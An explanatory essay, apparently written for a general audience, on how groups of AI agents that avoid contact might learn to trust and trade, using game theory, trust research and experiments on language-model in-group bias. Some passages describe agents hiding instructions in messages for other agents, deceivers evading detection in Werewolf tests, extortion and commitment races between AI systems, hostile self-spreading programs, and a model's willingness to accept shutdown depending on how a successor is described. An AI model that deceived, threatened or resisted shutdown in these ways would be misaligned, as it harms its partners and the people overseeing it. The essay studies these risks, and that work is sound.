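# How groups of AI agents that avoid contact can come to trust and trade with one another

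## Groups, contact and trust: the basic situation

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a repeating cycle in which the agent plans, acts with its tools and observes the result. Companies and private users run many such agents, and some now deal with strangers on the open internet, where no common authority oversees agents with different owners. Reid and colleagues call distrust the default in these encounters and advise owners to assume that an unknown agent may be trying to exploit theirs, however cooperative it first appears. At the companies they consulted in mid-2026, agents that dealt with outsiders mostly had narrow jobs and strict limits.

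This caution makes groups miss trades that would benefit them. Suppose that two owners each run a group of ten agents, and the two groups have never exchanged a message. The computing group has machines that sit idle at night. The software group has written and tested fixes for faults in programs that both groups use, but it lacks the machine time to test its next batch. Both groups would be better off if they traded nights of computing for fixes.

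A group here is a set of agents that share an owner, a label or a history and treat one another differently from outsiders. Contact is any exchange of messages, goods or services between members of different groups. Refusal is a policy of having no contact, which leaves a group with only what it can get alone. The danger to the computing group is an exploiter, a partner that takes what is offered and gives nothing back when doing so benefits it. A group's stake in an exchange is the amount it loses if the other side cheats. These words describe patterns of behaviour. Reid and colleagues, who describe agents as "negotiating" and "colluding", note that such terms do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

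### The exchange as a game

If either side refuses to trade, the machines stay idle, the fixes stay unsold, and both sides score 0, which leaves them no worse off than before. Each side gains 2 from an honest exchange, but a side that delivers and gets nothing back loses 8.

The figures are illustrative, but they are consistent if each side values what it hands over at 8 and what it receives at 10. The software group keeps its own copy of a fix, so its 8 is mostly lost sales. A side that cheats while the other delivers gains the full 10. If both cheat, nothing changes hands and each has wasted a little effort.

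| Payoff to one side | The other stays out | The other is honest | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is honest | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| It cheats | 0 | 10 | just below 0 |

The best-known model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor invites two prisoners in separate cells to confess and testify against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* retells it as a trade. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would be happiest with both caps. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his cap, and the same holds for Rose. So both keep their caps, although both would rather have swapped. The dilemma comes from the order of the payoffs. Cheating an honest partner is best, followed by mutual honesty, then mutual cheating, then being the only honest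 one. The two groups' payoffs follow the same order: 10, 2, just below 0 and −8.

Unlike the players in the prisoner's dilemma, the groups can refuse to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that when players can opt out for a payoff between those of mutual cheating and mutual honesty, cheating is no longer always the best move, because the best response to a cheat is to stay out. Mutual cheating is therefore no longer stable. Mutual refusal is stable because the computing group gains nothing by taking part if the software group stays out.

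Beraldo and Sugden (2015), in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, call this third option asocial, to distinguish it from cheating, which is antisocial. A group that refuses contact takes nothing from anyone. But the option to refuse does not remove the temptation to cheat for groups that take part, because a group that is certain of its partner's honesty still earns 2 by being honest and 10 by cheating.

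Beraldo and Sugden asked whether honest trade can survive in such a game when players are anonymous, never build up a reputation and care only about their own payoff. They found that it can, but only if the value of a completed trade varies from case to case and sometimes exceeds the gain from cheating. A player with an urgent need then takes the risk and trades honestly. Cheating limits itself, because when honest partners are scarce a would-be cheat does better by refusing to trade. However, the model never produces honest trade without some cheating, and universal refusal is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. For some payoffs, the state in which honest trade and cheating coexist is unstable, and the population spirals back to refusal. Groups of AI agents usually have more information, such as names and records, so the model is best read as a harder case than most of them face.

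There is some evidence that people benefit from being free to stay out of an interaction. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, argue that this freedom can raise total welfare and favour people who intend to cooperate, because they are more willing to play and so meet one another more often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants in their experiments judged strangers by their own tendencies and did not detect the strangers' character. AI agents may not judge strangers this way, and the experiments studied individuals who had no history of refusing each other.

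Cooperation is easier in the stag hunt. Rousseau imagined hunters who could catch a deer together, though any one of them could leave to catch a hare alone. In one common version with two hunters, each gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 3 for hunting a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. Each would hunt the stag if sure the other would too. Both hunting stag is stable, and so is both hunting hare, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. A hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to choose either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he hunts the hare.

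Refusing to trade is like hunting hare, because it is safe and a group can do it alone. The two games differ in why someone would let a partner down. A hunter who deserts gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, whereas a cheat in the exchange gains from the other side's loss. Confidence that the partner will cooperate is therefore enough to sustain cooperation in the stag hunt, but not in the exchange while cheating pays 10. If a penalty or the loss of later trade reduces that 10 by more than 8, honesty pays better than cheating and the exchange becomes a stag hunt, though one with a large possible loss. Many of the methods for starting trade between strangers aim to bring about this change, and many of the others aim to reduce the 8.

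In a stag hunt, even a simple learner can learn to cooperate. Fang, Kimbrough and colleagues (2002), in *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt*, had a trial-and-error program play 500 rounds against partners that followed fixed rules. Every run ended in mutual cooperation when the partner cooperated first and then copied the program's last move, but the program learned to defect against a partner that always defected. The program could not refuse to play, however, and a group that refuses contact cannot learn this way because it plays no rounds.

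The table also leaves out time. The software group can deliver a fix in a second, but the computing group needs forty nights to deliver its side. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The first to need help will have no reason to return it, so the other doesn't help, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Economists call it the hold-up problem when one side contributes early and benefits late, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats it as a central obstacle to cooperation between AI agents. In the running example, if the software group delivers first, it alone carries the whole stake of 8.

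### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is one side's estimate of how likely the other is to keep its part of an exchange, and trustworthiness is whether the other actually will. Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, treats trust as the truster's subjective estimate of a probability and trustworthiness as an objective probability that is a property of the trustee. He ties both to a particular behaviour, so the computing group might trust the software group to deliver working fixes but not to keep quiet about what it sees on borrowed machines.

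The computing group's estimate of the chance that the software group will deliver can be too low or too high. Suppose the computing group gains 2 if the software group delivers and loses 8 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 95 in 100, the trade is worth 1.5 to the computing group on average. But if the computing group puts the chance at 30 in 100, it expects to lose 5 and refuses, and both sides miss a good trade. If the two numbers are swapped, it expects to gain 1.5 and accepts a trade that loses it 5 on average. How much trust is enough depends on the payoffs, and with these the computing group expects to gain only if it puts the chance of delivery above 80 in 100.

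Many philosophers think this account leaves out something essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that a probability does not distinguish trust from mere reliance. People rely on an alarm clock, but it does not betray them if it breaks. Some hold that a trustworthy person must act from the right motive, such as goodwill. A decision about a single exchange requires only the probability. Motive matters when conditions change, because a partner that is honest only while others are watching will stop being honest when no one is.

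Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, show that this matters for current models. They had three models choose between packages of paid tasks for themselves and for another model, in a simulated world where each had to earn its upkeep. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 became more generous when told that future partners would see their choices. Claude Fable 5.1, which was already generous to nearly everyone, hardly changed. An outsider who saw the first two act generously in public would have learned little about how they behave in private. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in how the task is framed can shift all of these results, so they are better evidence that motives differ than of any one model's character.

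Trustworthiness also requires competence. A fix that crashes the computing group's machines may be a fraud or an honest mistake, and the damage looks the same either way. Reid and colleagues expect agents in open settings to lose the ability to tell the two apart. They cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which hidden deceivers try to escape detection. Agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the games, whereas the two sides are about evenly matched when competent humans play.

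### What a group adds to a pair

Everything so far would also apply to two individual agents, but the members of a group differ. If nine of the software group's agents are honest and one is an exploiter, an outsider that deals with one at random has a 90% chance of honest treatment. After a bad exchange, the outsider cannot tell whether the agent it met is typical of the group, and because all ten share a label, it may well blame all of them.

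That inference can be sound with AI agents, though it is often too hasty with people. An owner can start all ten agents from the same model with the same instructions. They will then tend to be honest together or cheat together, so one exchange with one member is good evidence about the other nine. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw can also repeat identically across the whole population, unlike in a workforce of independently minded employees. An exploiter that finds a way to cheat one of these agents has therefore probably found a way to cheat them all.

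News also spreads within a group, because agents under one owner can read the same files. If an outsider cheats one agent, the whole group can turn against that outsider within seconds. News of a good exchange can spread as quickly. One agent may lose 8, and all ten agents in its group may then refuse to trade with the outsider.

These last points are inferences from how such groups work, and few experiments test them. Hardly any experiments begin with two AI groups that refuse all contact; most put individual agents into a game or a market from the first round. In the simulated market of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), each agent keeps a running record of every partner it has traded with, including how many trades they completed and how often either side defected, so it can distinguish a reliable partner that has recently begun to cheat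 from a newcomer with no history. The record covers only individual partners, and applying its lessons to whole groups takes a further step.

### What is peculiar to AI agents

Owners can copy agents, which makes it hard to say who made a promise and who must keep it. If the software agent that agreed to the exchange has since become five agents, all five may owe the computing group fixes, or none may. The agents' own behavior doesn't settle the question, because it can depend on what another instance is called. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown when this earned 10,000 credits for another instance described as its "continuation", but almost never when that instance was described as a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical.

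An owner can also wipe an agent's memory. An agent without its records won't recognize another agent that cheated it before, and it may not know what it has promised. New names are also easy to create. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, warns that one adversary can create many identities to distort a reputation system (a Sybil attack). Reid and colleagues add that dismissal and liability, which keep many people honest, do not work on identities that come and go.

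Finally, the text an agent reads can change what it does next. A hostile sender in the software group can therefore word an offer to exploit the biases of the model that reads it, or hide instructions in the offer that the computing group's agents pass on to one another.

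## When refusing contact makes sense, and when it is a trap

### How much trust an exchange requires

The computing group needs trust above 0.8 because it stands to gain 2 and lose 8. More generally, for any single exchange, let g be the gain from an honest partner, l the loss to a cheat and p the trust. The group's average return is p × g − (1 − p) × l, which is positive only if p is greater than l/(g + l).

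| Exchange | Gain | Loss | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original exchange | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
| The same exchange at a tenth of the size | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| An insurer repays 6 of the 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| The goods received are worth 16 instead of 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| A cheat also destroys data worth 90 | 2 | 98 | 0.98 |

Making an exchange smaller shrinks the gain and the loss together, so a partner must be just as likely to be honest for the exchange to be worthwhile. Small trials can still help because a mistake does less damage. Insurance lowers the threshold because it reduces the loss without reducing the gain. The last row describes a group that can reasonably refuse almost everyone, since even a partner with a 95% chance of being honest is too risky.

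In terms of odds, the rule is to accept if honesty is more than l/g times as likely as cheating. In Cato Unbound's *Pascal's Alien Wager* (2014), the economist Robin Hanson applies this comparison to whether humanity should broadcast its existence into space. He guesses that the loss from a destructive response is at least 1,000 times the gain from a helpful one, and that a helpful response is less than 100 times as likely as a destructive one. He therefore thinks broadcasting is a bad idea, and by his figures it would be so even if help were 99 times as likely as destruction.

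People seem to demand better odds than the arithmetic requires before they trust someone. In an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser, described in Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), participants would enter a lottery if their chance of winning was at least 37%, but would take the risky option in a trust game only if the chance of meeting a trustworthy person was at least 54%. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that being betrayed feels worse than being unlucky. A later study only partly replicated the result. An AI agent has no obvious reason to demand this extra margin, although a model trained on human writing might do so anyway.

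### How refusal preserves a false belief

Suppose each group's trust in the other is 0.6. Each then expects to lose 2 on average from an exchange, so both refuse. If 60% of outsiders really are honest, refusing saves both groups money. But if 95% are honest, each group gives up an average of 1.5 per refused exchange. Neither can notice this, because a refused exchange doesn't reveal what the partner would have done, so trust stays at 0.6 for as long as they keep refusing.

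Too much trust is less persistent than too little, because a trusting group trades and learns from being cheated. Suppose a group gives its initial belief the weight of ten past exchanges. If it starts with trust of 0.9 in outsiders who are honest only 60% of the time, its trust falls below the threshold of 0.8 after six exchanges on average, by which point it has lost about 12. If it starts with trust of 0.6 in outsiders who are honest 95% of the time, it would need about 14 exchanges for its trust to rise above the threshold, but it has none because it refuses to trade.

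*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Learners return to options they overrate and discover their mistake, but they avoid options they underrate. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that trying an option less after bad results is enough to produce the effect, even without avoiding it completely. In its example, an option's payoffs vary randomly around an average of zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. With the later results included, a first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17, whereas a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Nearly 59% of such learners end up with a negative average.

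A group of AI agents could reason without error and still be too pessimistic about outsiders. Denrell proves that when a good start leads to more sampling, most learners end up too pessimistic even if they weigh all their evidence correctly, although their beliefs are accurate on average across the population. In Denrell's example, the bias disappears in the long run as samples accumulate. So a group that rarely deals with outsiders will correct itself slowly, and a group whose owner has forbidden all contact will not correct itself at all, because even accidental encounters have stopped.

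*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) supports this account with an experiment on people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game for money. They greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when paid for accurate estimates. Participants who learned what every stranger would have done, including those they had declined to trust, became less cynical than participants who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted. A public record of how outsiders treated others might have the same effect on AI groups, though the experiment tested individuals, not groups with a policy of refusal.

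Outside information matters most once a relationship has stopped. *Why Good Experience Can End Joint Activity* (Zhang, 2026) models couples who stop a shared activity because one partner's agreement starts to look like self-interest instead of a favour. Their reason differs from the two groups', but they end up in the same position, because they get no new evidence and better feedback from the activity can't help a pair that no longer does it. In the paper's main simulation, replacing feedback from the activity with equally accurate outside feedback cut the couples' joint loss over 84 days from 14.8% to 8.4%. In another case, however, free outside information made couples worse off, because it removed a partner's reason to accept the activity at a loss in order to prove something. A public record could likewise give an honest group less reason to make a first offer at a loss.

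The threshold of 0.8 applies to a single exchange and is too strict for a group that can keep trading. Suppose a partner either always delivers or always cheats, and the computing group stops trading after being cheated once. With trust of 0.6, the group expects to lose 2 on the first exchange. Each later exchange adds 1.2 to its expected total, because it happens only if the partner delivered the first time. Three exchanges are therefore enough to make the first worthwhile. The calculation fails against an exploiter that behaves well until more is at stake, but it shows that the groups are trapped partly because they judge each exchange as if it were the last.

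### Closed circles and open markets

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied the human version of this trap. Surveys and experiments had found that Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do, which is surprising if a collectivist culture encourages trust. Yamagishi argued that people in closed circles trust their partners because they know each other, expect to meet again and have reputations to protect, so they get little practice in judging strangers. A closed circle protects its members from being cheated, but they miss the chance to work with outsiders, who may include the best partner.

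Yamagishi called the habit of expecting good treatment from newly met people general trust, and considered it a form of intelligence, not naivety. As Carter and Weber (2010) summarise the reasoning, people who trust more take more social risks and are cheated more often, so they learn more about how to recognise cheats. People who trust less avoid these losses but miss the chance to learn from them.

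Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato turned the theory into a simulation in 2002. It had 1,000 simple agents in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. The agents had no language and learned by trial and error. In each round, an agent either stayed in its neighbourhood or entered an open market, and the program paired it with a random partner there. The agent could then cooperate, cheat or leave. If both partners cooperated, each got 0.7 minus an opportunity cost, which fell from 1 towards 0 as the pool of possible partners grew. An agent that cooperated with a cheat got −0.5, and one that left got −0.2.

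Agents could decide whom to trust in two ways. Parochial agents trusted anyone except newcomers, while the others looked for signs of a partner's character. These signs were reliable if the partner was firmly honest or firmly dishonest, but no better than chance if the partner wavered. Agents also copied neighbours who had done well. The main variable was mobility, the rate at which agents moved between neighbourhoods.

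The original abstract, reprinted in *A Replication That Failed* (Will and Hegselmann, 2008), reports that agents with low mobility rarely met strangers, trusted only their neighbours and avoided the market. With moderate mobility, agents learned to read signs of trustworthiness and traded outside their neighbourhoods. With very high mobility, there was too little trustworthiness for reading the signs to be worth the effort. *Reply to Will and Hegselmann* (Macy and Sato, 2008) describes an equilibrium that closely resembles the two AI groups, in which every agent trusts and cooperates at home and no agent ever enters the market.

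The results depended on details of the model. Will and Hegselmann rebuilt it from the published description and found that mobility raised trust, but they did not find that trust collapsed at the highest mobility. Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, then examined the source code and found that newcomers did not revise their willingness to enter the market until they had spent a full round in their new neighbourhood. He thought this assumption was unintended, and when he removed it, mobility no longer affected trust in strangers. Macy and Sato replied that his version still had agents learning at the maximum speed. At half that speed, trust in strangers nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, and fell beyond that. They had already called the simulations "existence proofs", meaning that they show how mobility could raise trust under certain conditions but do not establish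 that it does.

Other work has similar findings. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* reports evolutionary simulations in which low mobility led agents to favour their own group, and archival data showing less hostility to outsiders in places where people move house more often. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* found that, in both the United States and Japan, people who thought others could easily form new relationships returned cooperation more and punished defection less.

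For AI agents, the closest equivalent to mobility is contact that happens for reasons other than trade, as when an owner lends an agent to a project shared with another company. Some contact of this kind would probably help a closed group learn about outsiders, but the simulations do not test it. They also leave out a serious danger, because cheats in Macy and Sato's model cannot fake the signs of honesty, whereas a language model can easily produce a message that sounds sincere.

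Closed groups can also be better at some things. *Persistent parochialism* argues that networks that favour insiders survive in modern societies because they solve economic problems that markets and governments handle badly. A group of agents with shared records and a common owner may police its members with less effort than any outside court could. That is a good reason to keep trading inside the group, but it doesn't show that the group judges outsiders correctly.

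### Whether even listening is dangerous

A group could refuse to trade but still read what outsiders send. This would take little effort and might supply evidence the group lacks, so refusing all contact needs a stronger argument, that reading messages is itself dangerous. This argument has several versions, which don't all apply to the same groups.

**Threats.** Suppose the software group knows of a flaw in the computing group's machines and threatens to publish it unless the computing group pays 3. Publication would cost the computing group 8, so if it considers only this threat, it will pay. But if the software group knows that the computing group never reads messages, it has no reason to make the threat, because the threat cannot work.

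A group that reads its messages can get the same protection from a policy of never paying. If carrying out the threat would leave the software group any worse off, it gains nothing by threatening a group that won't pay. The policy works only if outsiders know about it and believe it, but the same is true of not reading, since a blackmailer who doesn't know that the message went unread may publish the flaw anyway. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a threat. "Pay 3 or we publish" is a threat and "pay 3 or we won't sell you the fix" is ordinary bargaining, but an agent with a crude rule might treat them alike.

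Threats are most dangerous when one side is much stronger. Two groups of similar strength can retaliate against each other, and each loses future trade if it becomes known for extortion. A group facing an outsider it cannot hurt has neither protection. If it refuses every demand made under threat, the outsider may harm it severely as a warning to others.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how one side can lose by learning what another has already decided. The example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins only if the other driver sees it happen and swerves to avoid a crash.

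The honest exchange between the two groups creates 4 units of value, which they could split evenly or unevenly. If the software group irrevocably commits to taking 3.5 and the computing group learns of this, the computing group must choose between 0.5 and nothing. The commitment would be pointless if the software group knew that the computing group could not learn of it. Kokotajlo points out that an agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment came first. Each side therefore has a motive to commit early and to avoid finding out about the other until it has committed.

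But both sides can reason this way. If each commits to taking 3 of the 4 without looking at what the other has done, no deal is possible. Kokotajlo gives a more extreme case in which two powerful AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, they go to all-out war. Their refusal to listen caused the war, since either system could have chosen a compatible rule if it had known about the other.

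Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may not avoid this, because the pressure to commit first pushes them to decide before they have thought enough. He introduces the post as "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and ends by saying he is not certain that the problem is a big one. Six years later, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* took the opposite view. Its original solution required each side not to simulate the other until it had committed, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that a suitable rule can stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

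Under a simple rule of this kind, the computing group accepts unfair demands only some of the time. If the software group demands 3 of the 4, the computing group can accept 60% of the time. The software group then expects 1.8, less than the 2 it would get from an even split. If the software group demands 2.2 because it sincerely has a slightly different idea of fairness, the computing group can accept 90% of the time. The demand is still unprofitable, but the deal fails only 10% of the time. The rule protects the computing group even though the group listens to demands, and it works better when the software group knows about it.

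This danger exists even when neither side is stronger. In the game of chicken, both drivers have the same options and payoffs, and the advantage goes to whichever driver is known to be committed to driving straight. Two evenly matched groups of AI agents could face this danger in an ordinary negotiation, particularly if their owners can prove to each other what instructions the agents will follow.

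An outsider may also steer a listener with true statements. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a cautious player who knows nothing reliable about how the other player will behave and so picks the option with the best worst case. In the first example, the cautious player goes left or right, and the other player then makes the final choice. Left gives the cautious player 0 or 2, and right gives 1 or 3. The cautious player goes right, because the worst result there is 1, and gets 3.

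Now the other player truthfully promises that if the cautious player goes left, the result will be 2 instead of 0. The worst case on the left is now 2, so the cautious player goes left and gets 2. Its guaranteed result has risen from 1 to 2, but its actual result has fallen from 3 to 2. The other player's result has risen from 2 to 3. The promise was true, but the cautious player did worse because the other player said nothing about the right-hand side.

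Artemov and Prud'homme prove that if each player makes n two-way choices, n promises are enough to bring about any outcome that can be induced at all. Such a game can end in 4ⁿ ways, so with ten choices each, ten promises are enough in a game with more than a million possible endings.

Many outcomes cannot be induced. In one example, the cautious player's possible results run from 0 to 15. It is guaranteed 10 without any promises, and the other player can steer it only to 10, 11, 14 or 15. A promise also has no effect unless it rules out the worst result. The method relies on the manipulator understanding exactly how the listener decides, while the listener makes no guess about the manipulator. In the first example, a listener who asked what would happen on the right would have kept its 3, so the sensible defence is usually to ask for more information.

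A group that refuses all contact because it might lose 8 is following the same best-worst-case rule. Under that rule, it will not trade however good the odds are, because it could still lose. A binding promise to deliver would persuade it to trade, because the promise removes the possible loss and guarantees a gain of 2. Such promises, which Artemov and Prud'homme treat as a tool of manipulation, are therefore also among the few things that could bring an extremely cautious group into an honest exchange.

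**Hostile programs.** The argument against listening is strongest if a message can take over whoever reads it. Turchin makes this argument about the search for alien signals in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. He assumes that a dangerous AI can be written as a program small enough to transmit, and that aliens live close enough to send it but too far away to come themselves. In his scenario, a bright artificial beacon draws astronomers to a weaker signal. Pictures in that signal explain the symbols for electronic parts, then show how to build a simple computer, and finally provide a program to run on it.

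The message must also give people a reason to run the program. Turchin's suggestions include a promise of cures and cheap energy, an offer of power over rivals, and a warning about an enemy that only a galactic alliance can defeat. Most recipients might refuse, but it takes only one careless or ambitious group to run the program, and countries that fear falling behind would race to decode the message. He expects harmful messages to be common because a message that makes its recipients retransmit it will spread further than one that doesn't. He advises keeping such a signal and its location secret, running no alien programs, and waiting until humanity has its own advanced AI.

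Many researchers in the field disagree. Turchin reports that the astronomer Seth Shostak knows of the risk but does not consider it serious, and that another writer, Penny, sees no reason to stop listening when the probability is unknowable. Programmers objected to an earlier version of the idea because computers keep data and programs in separate areas of memory, and because aliens could not guess how human software works. Neither objection applies to AI agents, because a language model receives data and instructions as one stream of text, and the sender may be running the same model. But to get from manipulating an agent to conquering a planet, a sender must be far more capable than the recipient, and two groups built from similar models do not differ that much. Experiments are needed to find out how far harmful instructions spread between agents.

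The argument can be extended to an agent that receives no message and only thinks about a distant superintelligence. To predict such a mind in detail, the agent might have to run something like it, and the simulated mind could then try to manipulate the agent or escape. The agent might also work out what threat the distant mind would make and give in to it. On this view, an AI that has no need to think about such minds should be built not to. The danger arises only if the agent can model a mind far too capable for its safeguards to contain, and even some people who worry about advanced AI think this too unlikely to be worth planning for. The argument gives the computing group no reason to avoid thinking about the software group.

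A group that refuses contact can also miss warnings from outsiders. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one AI agent knew which room was deadly and the others did not. In 79 runs, with 237 uninformed agents in total, the informed agent told the truth. Uninformed agents that openly doubted the warnings entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. The gap was larger for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 entered the room 75% of the time when sceptical and 10% when not.

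Doubt was associated with these deaths but may not have caused all of them. The association does not seem to come from agents resisting a warning that upset their plan, since only 15 agents had already been assigned to the deadly room, and they were less sceptical than the others. The agents had also heard the warnings before doubting them, so the result is only indirect evidence about groups that refuse to listen. The informant in these runs was honest, and if an informant were lying, the same scepticism could save an agent's life.

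## Do AI agents favour their own group?

The two groups have so far refused to trade because each thinks outsiders are too likely to cheat. People often treat outsiders worse without weighing that risk, and AI agents trained on human writing might do the same. The standard test is the minimal-group experiment, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971. They divided people into groups on a trivial basis, such as a preference for one of two abstract painters. Each person then divided rewards between a member of their own group and a member of the other, keeping nothing for themselves. As Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), people favoured their own group even though its members had no shared history or beliefs and had never dealt with one another. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, puts the usual gap between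 the two shares in humans at about 35% of the pool, or roughly 6.75 to 3.25 when ten points are divided.

### Labels matter less when giving has a cost

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether agents favour their own group, using fifteen OpenAI models, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. Each simulated society had eight agents in two groups with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent had a log of what it had given and received, which showed every agent's group.

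After the ten rounds, each agent made a series of decisions, with no memory of its earlier answers in the series. In some decisions the agent could not see the log, in some it could not see the labels, and in some it faced strangers instead of familiar partners. This let Chen separate the effect of the label from the effect of the shared history. Favouritism here means the points an agent gives to the insider minus the points it gives to the outsider.

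Chen used two versions of the task. In one, as in Tajfel's task, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the other, it could keep any points it didn't give away.

GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group by 6.2 points when giving was free but by only 1.8 when giving had a cost, based on a group label with no history. The label had a large effect on twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models when giving was free. Among those twelve, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving had a cost.

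Shared history showed the opposite pattern, adding 0.4 points of favouritism for GPT-4.1 mini when giving was free and 3.8 when it was costly. In the costly version, it added about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 models. Chen attributes the small effect in the free version to a ceiling, since most of the points already went to insiders because of the label alone, which left little room for history to add more.

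Part of the label's effect came from the wording of the task. In the version where agents gave up nothing by giving points, the prompt told them that they would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of agents giving all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter, although agents still gave up nothing. Adding the option to keep points reduced the share to zero. Chen concludes that a choice between two sides, with nothing to lose, encourages a model to act out its group membership. The points had no use outside the game, however, so even the version with the option to keep them is a mild test compared with one where agents could lose forty nights of computing.

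The history effect grew with the number of rounds. It was close to its maximum after two rounds in GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, but was still rising after ten in several other models. The effect also extended to strangers. When a newcomer from each group joined and neither had dealt with anyone yet, GPT-4.1 mini gave the newcomer with its own label about 3.5 points more than the label alone would explain. An agent from the software group could therefore be treated worse because of exchanges it took no part in.

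History made agents more generous overall, as well as teaching them whom to give to. Without it, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, but with it, all but two of the models kept less than 3.

### Agents copy what they have watched their group do

Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones to find out what agents learned from the history. In one script, each group favoured its own members. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the outsiders. In a fourth, groups favoured their own members, but the particular insider in the test had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous.

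The table gives the favouritism that followed in the costly version, with labels hidden. A negative number means that the outsider received more.

| Model | Groups favoured their own | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
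| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

For all fifteen OpenAI models, favouritism was at most 1.6 points after an even history and negative after a history of favouring outsiders. Agents that were loyal to their group as such, or were reciting what psychology textbooks say about groups, would have favoured insiders whatever the history. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed.

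An individual's record can override favouritism towards the group. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. Visible group labels shifted some mid-sized models back towards the insider. GPT-4.1, for example, went from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the insider by 0.5. A good record should therefore help outsiders most when they deal with capable agents and their group label is not prominent.

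Favouritism also depends on agents being able to connect a partner with its record. When Chen hid the labels and gave familiar partners new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. Earlier researchers had treated favouritism that continues after labels are hidden as a sign of lasting group bias, but in these societies the agents were recognising individuals.

Some of the newest models Chen tested showed no favouritism in the live games. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved similarly. However, Astra favoured insiders by 5.6 points after a scripted history of favouritism. Its live societies stayed fair because its agents split the points evenly in the first round and so only ever observed even splits. Opus 5.5, by contrast, mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own side, even when everyone else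 showed it, though it did copy generosity towards outsiders.

The size of the history effect also depends on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. On the nine stronger models, it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings. The label effect in the costly version was small under every wording. The main findings are therefore well supported for stronger models, but a smaller model's result under a single wording is weak evidence.

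### Betrayal, repair and changing sides

Agents can also turn against members of their own group. Chen added five scripted rounds in which two members of an agent's own group mistreated it while the rest of the group went along. On 12 of the 15 models, the agent then gave far less even to members who had not taken part. It did not become more generous to outsiders, and on most models it kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points. When mistreated agents could join a neutral third group, at least 92% of them on 14 models paid three points to leave.

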